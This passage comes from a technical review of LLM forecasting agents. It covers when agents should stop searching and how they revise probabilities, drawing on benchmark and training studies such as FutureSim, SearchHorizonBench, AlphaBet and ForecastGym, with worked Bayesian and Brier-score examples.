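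Both results come from questions whose answers are already on record, so the agent can stop when it finds them. A forecasting agent has no such signal, because no page from before the event contains the outcome. The closest evidence on forecasting comes from *FutureSim*, which ran GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, the model made many more tool calls than at lower settings and was significantly more accurate, but the highest setting did not improve accuracy further. Effort also changes how long the model reasons, so developers can't use this test to decide how many calls to allow.

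An agent may use a limited budget better if it keeps track of what is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent designed to do this was tested on 200 difficult web-search questions and beat a majority vote over parallel runs at every budget tested. Smaller models often use up their whole budget when told what it is, as shown by the experiment below with deliberately broken search tools.

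### The model's own confidence

Several early methods based the decision to retrieve on the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty. In FLARE (2023), the model drafts its next sentence and searches if the draft contains words it gave a low probability. Self-RAG (2023) trains a model to produce markers that request retrieval and grade the results. Adaptive-RAG (2024) uses a classifier to sort questions by complexity, then chooses no retrieval, one round or several. All three were designed for general text and factual questions rather than forecasts.

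A model's confidence can be misleading when its searches have missed important evidence. In one run published by Afifi and colleagues, their trained model answered a question about a diplomatic meeting between Trump and Iran. Two of its three searches were about 2024. As it read old material, it lowered its probability from 0.15 to 0.08, while its stated confidence rose from low to medium. Its last search returned an April 2026 article about nuclear talks already under way. The model raised its probability to 0.75, but submitted 0.20 after reading that the talks were going through mediators.

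A single outcome is a poor test of a stopping decision. If the model had stopped at medium confidence, it would have answered without knowing about the talks but scored better, because the question resolved No and 0.08 was closer to that outcome than 0.20.

Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep searching after they have judged the results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using factual questions and a search tool they could break. A broken search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. In some runs the tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately was not always right. The agent had eight actions. The researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask it whether each result was useful.

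The models described a broken tool's results as useless 97 to 100% of the time, but this rarely led them to stop. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix this. When the prompt stated the budget, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly answered on their last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, those models moved their answers to the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls to a broken tool, without succeeding more often. Telling Qwen3-8B that it could answer from memory made it stop too early, often before a tool that was about to recover had returned anything useful.

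A rule in the harness that forced the agent to answer after five consecutive results it had judged useless raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across failure patterns from 50.1% to 59.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, however, succeeded less often with the rule (23.7%) than when the prompt simply stated the budget (32.8%). The rule's advantage is that the stopping point depends on the evidence and doesn't change when a developer raises the cap.

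*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar control, which stops the search after several results in a row with low estimated usefulness. The control can also make the agent search once more if the agent tries to answer too soon.

A forecasting harness would need a more careful definition of a useless result. If three searches for a strike announcement find nothing, that is evidence that nobody has called a strike, provided the search tool works, it covers the local press, and no filter has removed the relevant pages. The harness should therefore tell the agent whether a search found no pages or a filter blocked the pages it found.

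### Measuring what another search adds

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) directly measures the value of further searching. It tests factual questions, not forecasts, and most of the questions require an agent to connect facts from several Wikipedia pages.

One way to test whether an agent should keep searching is to save everything it has seen up to some point and compare two ways of continuing. In one, the agent has to answer from what it already has. In the other, it can make up to three more searches first. The test repeats both several times because the same agent can give different answers from the same starting point. On a question about Leonard Nathan's birthplace, the agent was right in one of four runs without further searches and in all four with them.

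On 400 test questions, searching raised the success rate from 69.38% to 73.56%, while average token use rose from 1,069 to 6,829. To compare the two, Ning and colleagues set a price on tokens, measured in correct answers. At their main price of 0.005 per thousand tokens, the extra 5,760 tokens cost

$$0.005 \times \frac{6829 - 1069}{1000} = 0.0288,$$

or 2.9 percentage points of success. The search gained 4.2 points, so it was worth about 1.3 points after costs.

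That price would suit a user who pays \$1 per million tokens and values each additional correct answer at 20 cents. At the same token cost, searching on every question isn't worthwhile if an additional correct answer is worth less than about 14 cents.

On a second set of 1,632 questions, searching raised success by an average of 5.7 points, but the gain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. Searching helped a lot on some questions, made little difference on many, and lowered the chance of a correct answer on others. An agent that could predict which questions would benefit would avoid many searches. Ning and colleagues used two trial runs of each option to choose between answering and searching. Not counting the tokens used in those trials, this method scored 2.5 points higher than the best fixed policy after a deduction for token use.

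Without trial runs, none of the tested predictors accurately predicted how much searching would help on a given question. One used the difference between a model's stated chances of success with and without searching. It was much less accurate than assuming the average gain for every question, and correcting the model's answers with results from 120 earlier questions only made it as accurate as that assumption. The best predictor also used the question's type and explained 1.5% of the variation in gain. Among predictors trained on 1,100 questions with the same agent and search engine, the best explained only 0.7%.

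### Why difficulty is a poor guide

The same corrections made the model much better at predicting whether it would answer correctly. Its Brier score was 0.180, against 0.215 for always predicting the average success rate. But almost all of that improvement came from recognising which questions were hard, and the agent cannot tell from that where a search would help.

Suppose an agent has a 45% chance of answering one question correctly without searching and a 55% chance if it searches. On another question, the chances are 10% and 90%. Both questions average 50%, so they look equally hard, but searching adds 10 percentage points on the first and 80 on the second. A question can be hard because the agent lacks a fact that is easy to find, because the fact is not online, or because the agent has all the facts but combines them wrongly.

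Ning and colleagues show why an ordinary accuracy score can miss the distinction. Let $\ell$ be the average of the two predicted chances of success, with and without searching, and $f$ the difference between them. If the true values are $\ell^*$ and $\Delta$, the expected Brier score of the two predictions is

$$(\ell-\ell^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(f-\Delta)^2 + V,$$

where $V$ is the part due to chance. If the true chances are 50% and 70% and a model predicts 60% for both, it has the difficulty exactly right but sees no reason to search. Missing a gain of 20 points adds only 0.01 to its Brier score.

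A rule to search whenever a model is unsure would treat two 50% forecasts alike, even when a search is much more likely to change one than the other. Suppose the model puts both a close football match and a central bank's decision at 50%. If the teams' form and injuries are already in the prompt, another search will probably change little. If the bank's committee published a split vote last week and the model hasn't read it, a search could change the forecast substantially.

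### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to decide whether to search is to have the agent answer twice independently and search only if the answers differ. When Ning and colleagues tested this rule, the answers matched 65% of the time. Skipping those searches saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. Success was 1.87 points lower than with always searching. Under the main weighting of tokens against success, the net saving was worth 0.62 points, so the rule scored 1.25 points lower overall than always searching.

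The stopping rule would have done slightly worse than always searching even if its trial answers had used no tokens. The 3,451 tokens saved would have been worth 1.73 points, slightly less than the loss in success. If tokens are weighted heavily enough, the rule does beat always searching, but never searching then does better still. The rule does poorly because two runs of the same model often make the same mistake.

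For forecasts, agreement would mean that two probabilities are close, such as 0.62 and 0.66. Two runs that both missed the same news can easily be that close. On the Bank of Korea question, all eight FABench models rated a hold as likely before they searched. An agreement rule with a wide enough tolerance would have stopped them before they found the evidence that reversed their forecasts.

### Scores by number of searches

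A possibly simpler approach is to compare forecast accuracy after different numbers of searches. Lee and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in TimeSeek. A positive skill score means the model's forecasts were more accurate than the market price.

| Searches | Forecasts | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 48 | −0.811 |
| 4 to 7 | 152 | +0.109 |
| 8 to 12 | 238 | +0.007 |
| 13 or more | 312 | −0.115 |

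The best scores came with four to seven searches, but capping searches at seven would not necessarily improve the forecasts. The agent chose how often to search, and it may have searched longest on questions where it could not find good evidence. In that case, the questions caused both the extra searches and the poor scores. Lee and colleagues give the same warning.

The skill score also makes the first row hard to interpret. Suppose those 48 forecasts were mostly about markets close to resolving, where the agent quickly found good evidence and the market's Brier score was only 0.02. A skill score of −0.811 would then mean the agent's Brier score was 0.036, or 0.016 worse than the market's. If the market scored 0.20 on the questions in the last row, a skill score of −0.115 would mean the agent scored 0.023 worse than the market. Lee and colleagues do not give the market's score for each row,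 so the row that looks worst may not have the largest errors.

In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research on Korean topics, most models searched more on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. But doubling the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for one model and raised it by 4.0 points for another. More searching was often a sign that a question was difficult, and it did not consistently lower or raise accuracy.

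FABench found that models which read more pages gained more from search, while TimeSeek found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on the questions it searched most. Both results can hold because FABench compared different models on the same questions, whereas TimeSeek compared different questions for one model. To find a good search limit, a developer would have to assign caps at random, for example 4, 8 or 16 searches, and compare the same model's scores on the same questions.

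### Training on outcomes

A model could instead learn when to stop searching from the results of its own forecasts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many resolved questions, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to better scores. However, this can only improve decisions that the model makes during training.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how Jeen, Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions. Research agents gathered material for each question beforehand, and the model forecast from that material, so it made no search decisions in training.

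The model's score on questions from a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the scores of the best general models tested. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%.

Training added 7 points when the model had the stored research and a tool for building probability distributions, but only 3 when it had neither. Better evidence may make training more effective, but the tool may also explain some of the difference, since both were removed together. Because the stored research never changed, the model could learn to use it better but not to search for something else or stop searching.

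Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, letting it search, read pages and look up data series during training. The model tried each question eight times and received a reward of one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if it never submitted a forecast. After training, its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Afifi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to search and also learned when not to search.

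The accuracy results do not support such a strong claim. The trained model scored 0.254, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, and it beat Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.002 on 265 questions, with no uncertainty interval reported. A gap that small could easily be chance, since the scores for forecasts of 0.20 and 0.35 differ by about 0.08 on a single question that resolves No. Afifi and colleagues point to a larger lead of 0.007 on the 104 questions where the market was least certain, but the trained model scored 0.274 on those questions, which is worse than a constant 0.5 by a wider margin.

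The drop in searches also does not necessarily reflect better judgment. The harness allowed only three searches per question, so the untrained model, which averaged 3.8 attempts, exceeded the limit by at least 0.8 attempts per question on average. If the trained model rarely exceeded it, training removed at most 0.75 searches per question that could have returned results.

The filter against leaked answers provides another explanation. It blocked many results and pages, including the first two pages the trained model tried to read in the Iran example. Afifi and colleagues report that, after training, the model was less likely to search again when its results were empty or filtered. That is sensible in a harness where another attempt is likely to fail too, but in ordinary use, where no filter blocks recent pages, it could make the model give up too early.

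The reward penalised failing to answer but not searching. The model submitted a forecast on 79% of questions before training and on almost all of them afterwards. A forecast of 0.5 received a reward of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for no answer, so forecasting 0.5 on the 21% it had left unanswered would have raised the average reward by 0.042. The model also had a limit of ten turns, and it may have cut back on searches partly because it had learned to finish within that limit.

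The better calibration doesn't show that the model learned when to search either. In a separate version of the experiment without search, calibration error fell by 39%, from 0.170 to 0.103. A model can lower its calibration error just by moving extreme forecasts closer to the overall frequency of Yes outcomes.

### Separating better searching from better forecasting

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *AlphaBet* whether training improved the evidence a model collects. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to search and forecast on 1,028 events, most of them at several dates before the outcome. They tested it on *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark that limits agents to the news available on each date.

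The researchers then saved the articles the model had collected before and after training, and gave each collection to four models that could not search. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice the usual score.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
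|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

All four models forecast better from the articles that the trained model found, by 0.011 to 0.016. The difference was statistically significant for each model, including the two that had no part in the training, so the trained model had become better at finding evidence. But given the same articles, the trained version of GLM-4.5-Air beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. About four fifths of the total improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Afifi and colleagues did not run this test, so some or all of their model's improvement may also have come from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, not from better searching.

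The AlphaBet study also shows why fewer searches alone are not a sign of success. Ye and colleagues trained another copy of GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which uses fixed retrieved material. With search tools, this copy made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse, at 0.765 versus 0.731, although it did slightly better on a second benchmark. Training on material that a model didn't gather itself may teach it to skip research it needs.

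### Rewarding the search process

Outcomes are only a rough signal of whether a model stopped searching at the right time, because a forecast can turn out badly after a good search, or well by luck after a careless one. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (November 2026), Chai, Liao and colleagues replaced the outcome with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade the agent's work. The rubric also lets developers train on questions that have not yet resolved.

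The agent works in segments. At the end of each one, it writes down its current probabilities, evidence and remaining leads, and the harness clears the rest of the text. The grading model scores the segment on searching, use of evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. Each area has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. A serious error, such as an invented fact, replaces the whole score with −1.

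The search criteria cover whether the agent looks for information that could affect the forecast, addresses what is still unresolved, and stops when more retrieval would add little. If stopping is one of three search criteria, as this description suggests, it accounts for a fifteenth of the score. The grader also has to judge the decision to stop without seeing what the next search would have found. Ning and colleagues found that language models are bad at predicting this, so the grader may reward a decision to stop because it sounds reasonable.

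Training with the rubric improved the forecasts. Chai and colleagues first taught a 35-billion-parameter model to work in segments, then trained two versions with different reinforcement-learning methods. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 for the better version and 0.176 for the other. On 126 Polymarket questions, it improved from 0.162 to 0.147 and 0.160, respectively, while the market scored 0.134.

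The models searched about as much after the rubric training as before, so stopping earlier does not explain these gains. Multiplying the average number of segments by the average number of tool turns per segment gives about 15.0 turns per question before the training, compared with about 14.8 afterwards for the better version and 16.1 for the other. Both versions wrote more reasoning between searches, and the average length of their responses rose by 14% and 24%.

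Chai and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their agent would learn the best point to stop. The proof assumes that each segment carries a penalty and adds less information than the one before. The second assumption can fail in practice, as in the Iran example, where the last of three searches found the most important article. The rubric also doesn't explicitly penalise searching, and the proof doesn't cover the approximations in the training method they used.

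The agent records a probability in its notes at the end of each segment. A developer can check its stopping decisions more directly by scoring each of these probabilities after the event. Chai and colleagues found that Brier scores generally improved between the first set of notes and the last, which suggests that an agent stopping after its first segment would usually have stopped too soon.

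## Revising the probability when new evidence arrives

Many questions stay open for weeks after the first forecast while news keeps arriving. A forecaster has to decide whether each new item should change the probability, and by how much.

### Updating in odds

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, new evidence $E$ multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't:

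$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{Yes})}{P(E \mid \text{No})}.$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an interest-rate rise next month at 0.30, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. A newspaper then reports that a committee member who opposed the last rise now favours one. If such a report is four times as likely when a rise is coming as when one isn't, the odds become 1.71, and the probability is 1.71/2.71, or 0.63.

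An hour later, another site copies the same report. It would have done so whether or not a rise was coming, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 0.63. Multiplying the odds by four again would wrongly raise them to 6.86, a probability of 0.87. If the second site had its own source, its report would justify a further update, though usually a smaller one than the first, because both reporters may have spoken to the same people. A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability to 0.77.

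Counting the report twice adds $(0.87-0.63)^2$, or about 0.058, to the expected Brier score. Ignoring it and staying at 0.30 would add 0.110, so double counting is the smaller mistake here. Counting it three times would raise the probability to 0.96 and add about as much to the expected score as ignoring it.

Agents that search the web often find the same story on several sites. When Tao and colleagues replay recorded search results in ForecastGym, they merge near-duplicates so that repeated coverage does not count as more evidence. A reworded news agency story could still be counted as separate evidence, so an agent should record where each fact originally came from as well as the page it appeared on.

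A forecast may also need to change when no news arrives. Suppose there is a 30% chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire within ten weeks, and that the chance is the same each week until they sign. After five weeks without a ceasefire, the chance for the remaining five is 16%. So on questions with a deadline, a long series of small downward revisions can be correct, and doesn't show that the forecaster was slow to react.

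### Frequent small revisions

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less skilled forecasters made rare, large ones or re-entered their previous forecast. *FutureSim* cites this study and 2015 research on superforecasters by Mellers and colleagues as evidence that continual revision makes forecasts more accurate.

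The tournament data alone cannot show that revising in small steps makes forecasts more accurate, because the forecasters who updated often also knew more about the subject and read more. Researchers writing in Scientific American report some experimental evidence. They gave an hour of training to about half of their forecasters, chosen at random, and the trained group then revised more often, in smaller steps, and forecast more accurately. The training may also have improved accuracy in other ways.

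Forecasters who revise in small steps do so partly because they check for news often. Someone who reads the news every day gets a month's evidence in thirty pieces instead of all at once. Developers should therefore make an agent check often, but should not limit the size of its revisions. On the Bank of Korea question, for example, the models were right to cut their forecasts sharply once they found the split vote.

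There is a better test for overreaction. For a forecaster who reads evidence correctly, the expected square of each revision equals the expected fall in $p(1-p)$. Adding up all the revisions, including the last step to 0 or 1 when the question resolves, gives

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0).$$

After a first forecast of 0.30, the squared revisions should add up to 0.21 on average. If an agent's average total over many questions is far higher than expected, either it overreacts to news or its first forecasts were badly calibrated.

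### Comparing models' revisions with people's

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares models' revisions with those of the crowd on Metaculus. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a question with a news item. To find the news, the researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the preceding week, and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. Each model made one forecast as of the question's opening date, without news, and another as of the article's date, with the news item in the prompt.

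The six models, all small and open with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, matched the direction of the crowd's revision (up, down or unchanged) in 22 to 35% of cases, while random guessing would match in a third. When Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction, without any probabilities, the best model was right 49% of the time. They conclude that models often get the direction right but revise their probabilities too little.

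Some of this apparent failure comes from the test's design. The models answered on a scale of 1 to 10, so they could not register a change of two percentage points, while even a tiny move by the crowd counted as a change. The crowd had also seen everything published since the question opened, whereas the model was given a single news item.

Giving the models all the news items since the opening date didn't help, although it should have reduced the second problem. The two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often, at 32% and 30% instead of 35% and 34%. They also predicted more changes when the crowd's forecast had not changed, which would happen if they treated each item as a new reason to revise. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference.

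These models were far weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how a leading model would revise its forecast. But their results still show that adding all the news to the prompt does not guarantee a sensible revision.

### A written record of the forecast

The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* keeps a belief state, a short record of its probability, its confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. After each search or other tool call, it reads the result, rewrites the record, explains why the probability changed, and chooses its next action, all in one response. It can take up to ten steps.

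Murphy ran the same agent with and without the record on 400 ForecastBench questions. Each forecast was the average of five runs, and the prompt included the market price where one existed. The table shows the overall Brier Index without the record and the change when the record was added.

| Model | Without the record | Change | 95% interval | Change on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 | +5.3 |
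| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.12 to 3.02 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.002 | −0.6 |

The record clearly helped both Gemini models, and almost all of the gain came from market questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score fell from about 0.045 to 0.025. Part of this improvement may come from staying closer to the market price, which the model had been shown. Repeating that price would have scored 81.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the record and 84.2 with it, so about half of its gain only brought it level with the price.

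The record also made the Gemini models more consistent. On market questions, their standard deviation across runs fell from about 0.10 to 0.03, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. Murphy does not know why GPT-5.4 did not benefit, so a developer should test the record with the model they plan to use.

In one published run, an agent estimated the probability that the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after Donald Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The agent started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after a search suggested that attempts at renaming usually fail. It then found Trump's order and the new label on Google Maps, and rose to 0.65. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches. In its final answer, it lowered the probability to 0.28 because it gave more weight to signs that the site used static map images, which take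 years to update. The site did not display the name in time.

Revising from 0.05 to 0.65 multiplies the odds by 35. The order was public well before the question opened, so it seems more likely that the agent was correcting a bad early forecast than responding to very strong news. The squared revisions, including the final step to zero, add up to 0.78, while the expected total from a start of 0.50 is 0.25. One run is weak evidence, but a developer could calculate both figures automatically and look for agents whose forecasts often swing this far.

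Murphy also tested whether the agent needs its older search results once it has written the record. On 100 other questions, one version kept everything, while the other kept only the original instructions, the latest record and the newest result. The shorter version scored 2.4 index points higher, with an interval from −0.17 to 4.36. This is encouraging for saving tokens, but because the interval includes zero, it isn't clear evidence that removing the older text improves accuracy.

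### Calculating the update with Bayes' rule

The model in this agent outputs a new probability without calculating it. Murphy compared this with applying Bayes' rule explicitly on 80 questions, using the same evidence for both methods. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were Yes and, in a separate call, how typical it would be if the answer were No. The likelihood ratio was the first rating plus 0.5, divided by the second plus 0.5. For example, ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 3.4.

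Search results often repeat each other, so multiplying all the ratios counts some evidence more than once. Murphy reduced this by raising each ratio to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a correction called tempering. If two results are exact copies, a power of 0.5 gives the pair the same weight as a single result.

The best explicit version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the agent's own probabilities and 63.1 for the starting forecast with no evidence. It raised each likelihood ratio to the power 0.35, so a report four times as likely under Yes as under No would move a forecast from 0.30 to only 0.41. When the model rated each result without seeing any earlier evidence, the best power was 0.05, at which the evidence barely changes the forecast. The explicit method scored below the agent's own probabilities even though Murphy chose these powers on the same 80 questions,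 which should have favoured it.

The problem was the ratios put into Bayes' rule, not the rule itself. They were poor because a model finds it hard to judge how likely a page of text would be under each outcome. Asking the model directly for a ratio worked even worse, and the ratios it gave often pointed the wrong way. Odds are probably more useful for checking a revision afterwards. If one article has multiplied the odds by 35, the agent should be able to explain why that article was so unlikely to appear if the event wasn't coming.

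### What to carry from one day to the next

An agent that returns to a question after two days can start again, reread everything it has found, or continue from its last forecast. Tao and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare these options, giving it each question's recorded search results in order. In the main version, the model kept its previous forecast, the reasons for it, and short notes on the evidence, the important factors, and how it had been updating its forecast.

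The table shows the Brier score averaged over each question's lifetime, the average size of a revision, how often revisions went in the same direction as the market price, and how large they were relative to the market's moves.

| What the model kept | Brier score | Average revision | Same direction as market | Size relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, reasons and notes | 0.228 | 0.045 | 59% | 0.76 |
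| Forecast and reasons only | 0.232 | 0.049 | 59% | 0.83 |
| Nothing | 0.237 | 0.084 | 50% | 1.24 |
| All evidence so far, but no forecast | 0.232 | 0.059 | 49% | 0.91 |
| Keyword search of all evidence so far | 0.241 | 0.075 | 46% | 1.10 |

Without memory, revisions were almost twice as large and followed the market only half the time. With notes, revisions were about a quarter smaller than the market's moves, which suggests a mild underreaction if the market moved by the right amount.

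Most of this steadiness came from the previous forecast and its reasons, since adding notes changed little. The version that reread all the evidence had more information than the version with notes, but its revisions agreed with the market no more often than chance. A model that forecasts from scratch makes a slightly different judgment each time, so some of the difference between two forecasts is just this variation.

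The gain in accuracy was small. Keeping nothing worsened the Brier score by 0.010 (interval 0.002 to 0.018). The notes' advantage over rereading everything was not statistically significant, but they cut the text the model had to read from 19.5 million tokens to 9.5 million.

Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norges Bank's interest-rate decision in September 2026, all four models in the benchmark kept lowering their probability of a rise because their notes focused on softer inflation. The market price rose over the same period, and the bank raised its rate. Tao and colleagues attribute the error to the notes, which they say carried the wrong interpretation forward. But all four models read the same search results, which may have been one-sided, and no published run shows how a model without notes handled this question.

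The models sometimes made large revisions despite the notes. One question asked whether a release would score above 90 on Metacritic, and scores above that threshold appeared the day after it came out. All the models raised their forecasts sharply at their next update, while the market stayed below 0.5, and the answer was Yes. Claude Sonnet 5 also recovered by its next update after misreading the pages about a 2018 victory. An error that a later search result directly contradicts is probably easier to correct than a general impression, such as the idea that inflation is softening.

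### Three months of replayed news

The longest test of revision is *FutureSim*, published in May 2026. It contains 330 questions that resolved between January 1 and March 28, 2026, and replays the news one day at a time from December 24, 2025. Agents choose which questions to research and which forecasts to change, then advance to the next day. About 244,000 new articles arrive over the period.

The questions are open-ended, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister, and an agent can spread its probability over up to five answers. On the benchmark's skill score, an agent gets 0 for assigning no probability and −1 for putting 100% on a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 did best, ranking the right answer first on about 25% of questions.

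Some agents barely revised their forecasts. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made their forecasts on the first day and then kept advancing to the next day, so Goel and colleagues added instructions that encouraged updating. With these instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved considerably, but Qwen3.6 Plus still answered only 36.7% of the questions. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions and scored poorly.

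More activity does not guarantee better forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 took about as many actions as DeepSeek V4 Pro but scored much higher. In *RAP*, agents changed their predictions about research topics from one date to the next, but the changes did not reliably follow what happened.

Agents in *FutureSim* also treated explanations and lessons in their own old notes as facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this in several models but do not report how often. A note such as "the opposition is divided" may have begun as a guess from one article. An agent that later reads the note as fact counts its own guess as new evidence. Agents should therefore record what a source reported separately from what they inferred, and date both.

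Memory still helped overall. All three models that Goel and colleagues tested without note-writing did worse. When searches returned weak or old material, agents with notes often kept a reasonable earlier forecast, while agents without them were more likely to move towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

When GPT-5.5 stopped receiving news on the first day, it ranked the right answer first on only 17.9% of questions, down from 24.8%. Its skill score eventually fell below zero because the model kept becoming more confident without new evidence. Rereading the same articles should not have changed its probabilities, just as reading a second copy of a report should not.

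GPT-5.5 was right on 24.8% of questions when it revised its forecasts over three months, and on 31.2% when it forecast each question from scratch one day before it resolved. Its skill score was not significantly better when it started from scratch. Goel and colleagues see these results as a sign that the agent updates inefficiently. But the fresh forecasts had another advantage, because the agent could concentrate on one question at a time instead of managing 330.

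Goel and colleagues also started every agent from the poor first forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, but none reached the score of zero they would have received by withdrawing every forecast. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents became anchored to the bad starting forecasts. However, the prompt in the agents' custom harness included an instruction not to forecast a question from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. An agent that followed this instruction would keep a bad forecast until relevant news arrived, so the prompt may explain some of the anchoring.

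### Lessons from resolved questions

An agent can also apply lessons recorded from one question to another. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into narrow types and keeps two sets of lessons for each, one on which evidence is useful or misleading and one on how confident to be. When forecasting an app's position in next week's download chart, the agent might use these lessons to look for recent changes in rank and advertising, and to give little weight to how famous the brand is.

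After a question resolves, a model reviews it using later evidence and compares that review with the original forecast. The system then revises its lessons, trying to keep those that recur and drop details specific to one event. The Brier scores below are summed over all possible outcomes, as in the AlphaBet study.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Fixed lessons | Lessons revised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
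| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

The lessons helped in all four comparisons. In three of them, the fixed lessons produced most of the gain, and the weekly revisions added less. Both kinds of lesson seem useful, because removing either one worsened GPT-5-mini's score on FutureX from 0.187 to about 0.206.

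One result makes the size of these gains hard to trust. Chang and colleagues also ran the models without memory but with evidence from after each event. A model with that evidence should often find the answer and score close to zero, but GPT-5-mini scored 0.109 on Prophet Arena, worse than the 0.075 it scored with lessons and no later evidence. Chang and colleagues suggest that hindsight made the model overconfident, but that would not explain why it was so often wrong about events that had already happened. The later evidence may often have lacked the outcome.

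### When to search, revise or do nothing

When a new item arrives, an agent can compare it with its own record. The following rule combines the arithmetic with the experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Situation | Action | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The item repeats a fact from the same original source | Neither | Follows from Bayes' rule; no test has measured the benefit |
| The item adds a reliable, relevant fact | Revise from the last forecast, even if the change is small | Tao and colleagues tested keeping the last forecast; the evidence for small steps comes from people |
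| The item would change the forecast a lot but may be false, or it contradicts the record | Search, then revise | Follows from the value of information; untested as a trigger |
| Nothing has happened and the deadline is closer | Revise for the time that has passed | Follows from probability; untested in agents |
| The question is about to close | Search again | Lee and colleagues found the largest gains from search just before markets closed; *FutureSim* tested this priority only as part of a larger harness |

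The number of new pages is a poor trigger for revising a probability. In ForecastGym, more than 40% of the web addresses were new at every collection, and the size of the models' revisions was almost unrelated to the number of new addresses (a correlation of 0.02).

A doubtful item is worth checking when it would change the forecast substantially if true. Suppose the report about the committee member has an even chance of being invented. If it is genuine, the probability should be 0.63, and if it is invented, it should stay at 0.30. Until the agent knows, it should forecast the midpoint, 0.47. A search that settles the matter improves the expected Brier score by 0.027. If the dollar value of the search is half that improvement times the possible loss, a 24-cent search pays for itself once the loss exceeds about \$17. If a genuine report would raise the forecast only to 0.35, the loss would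 have to exceed about \$770.

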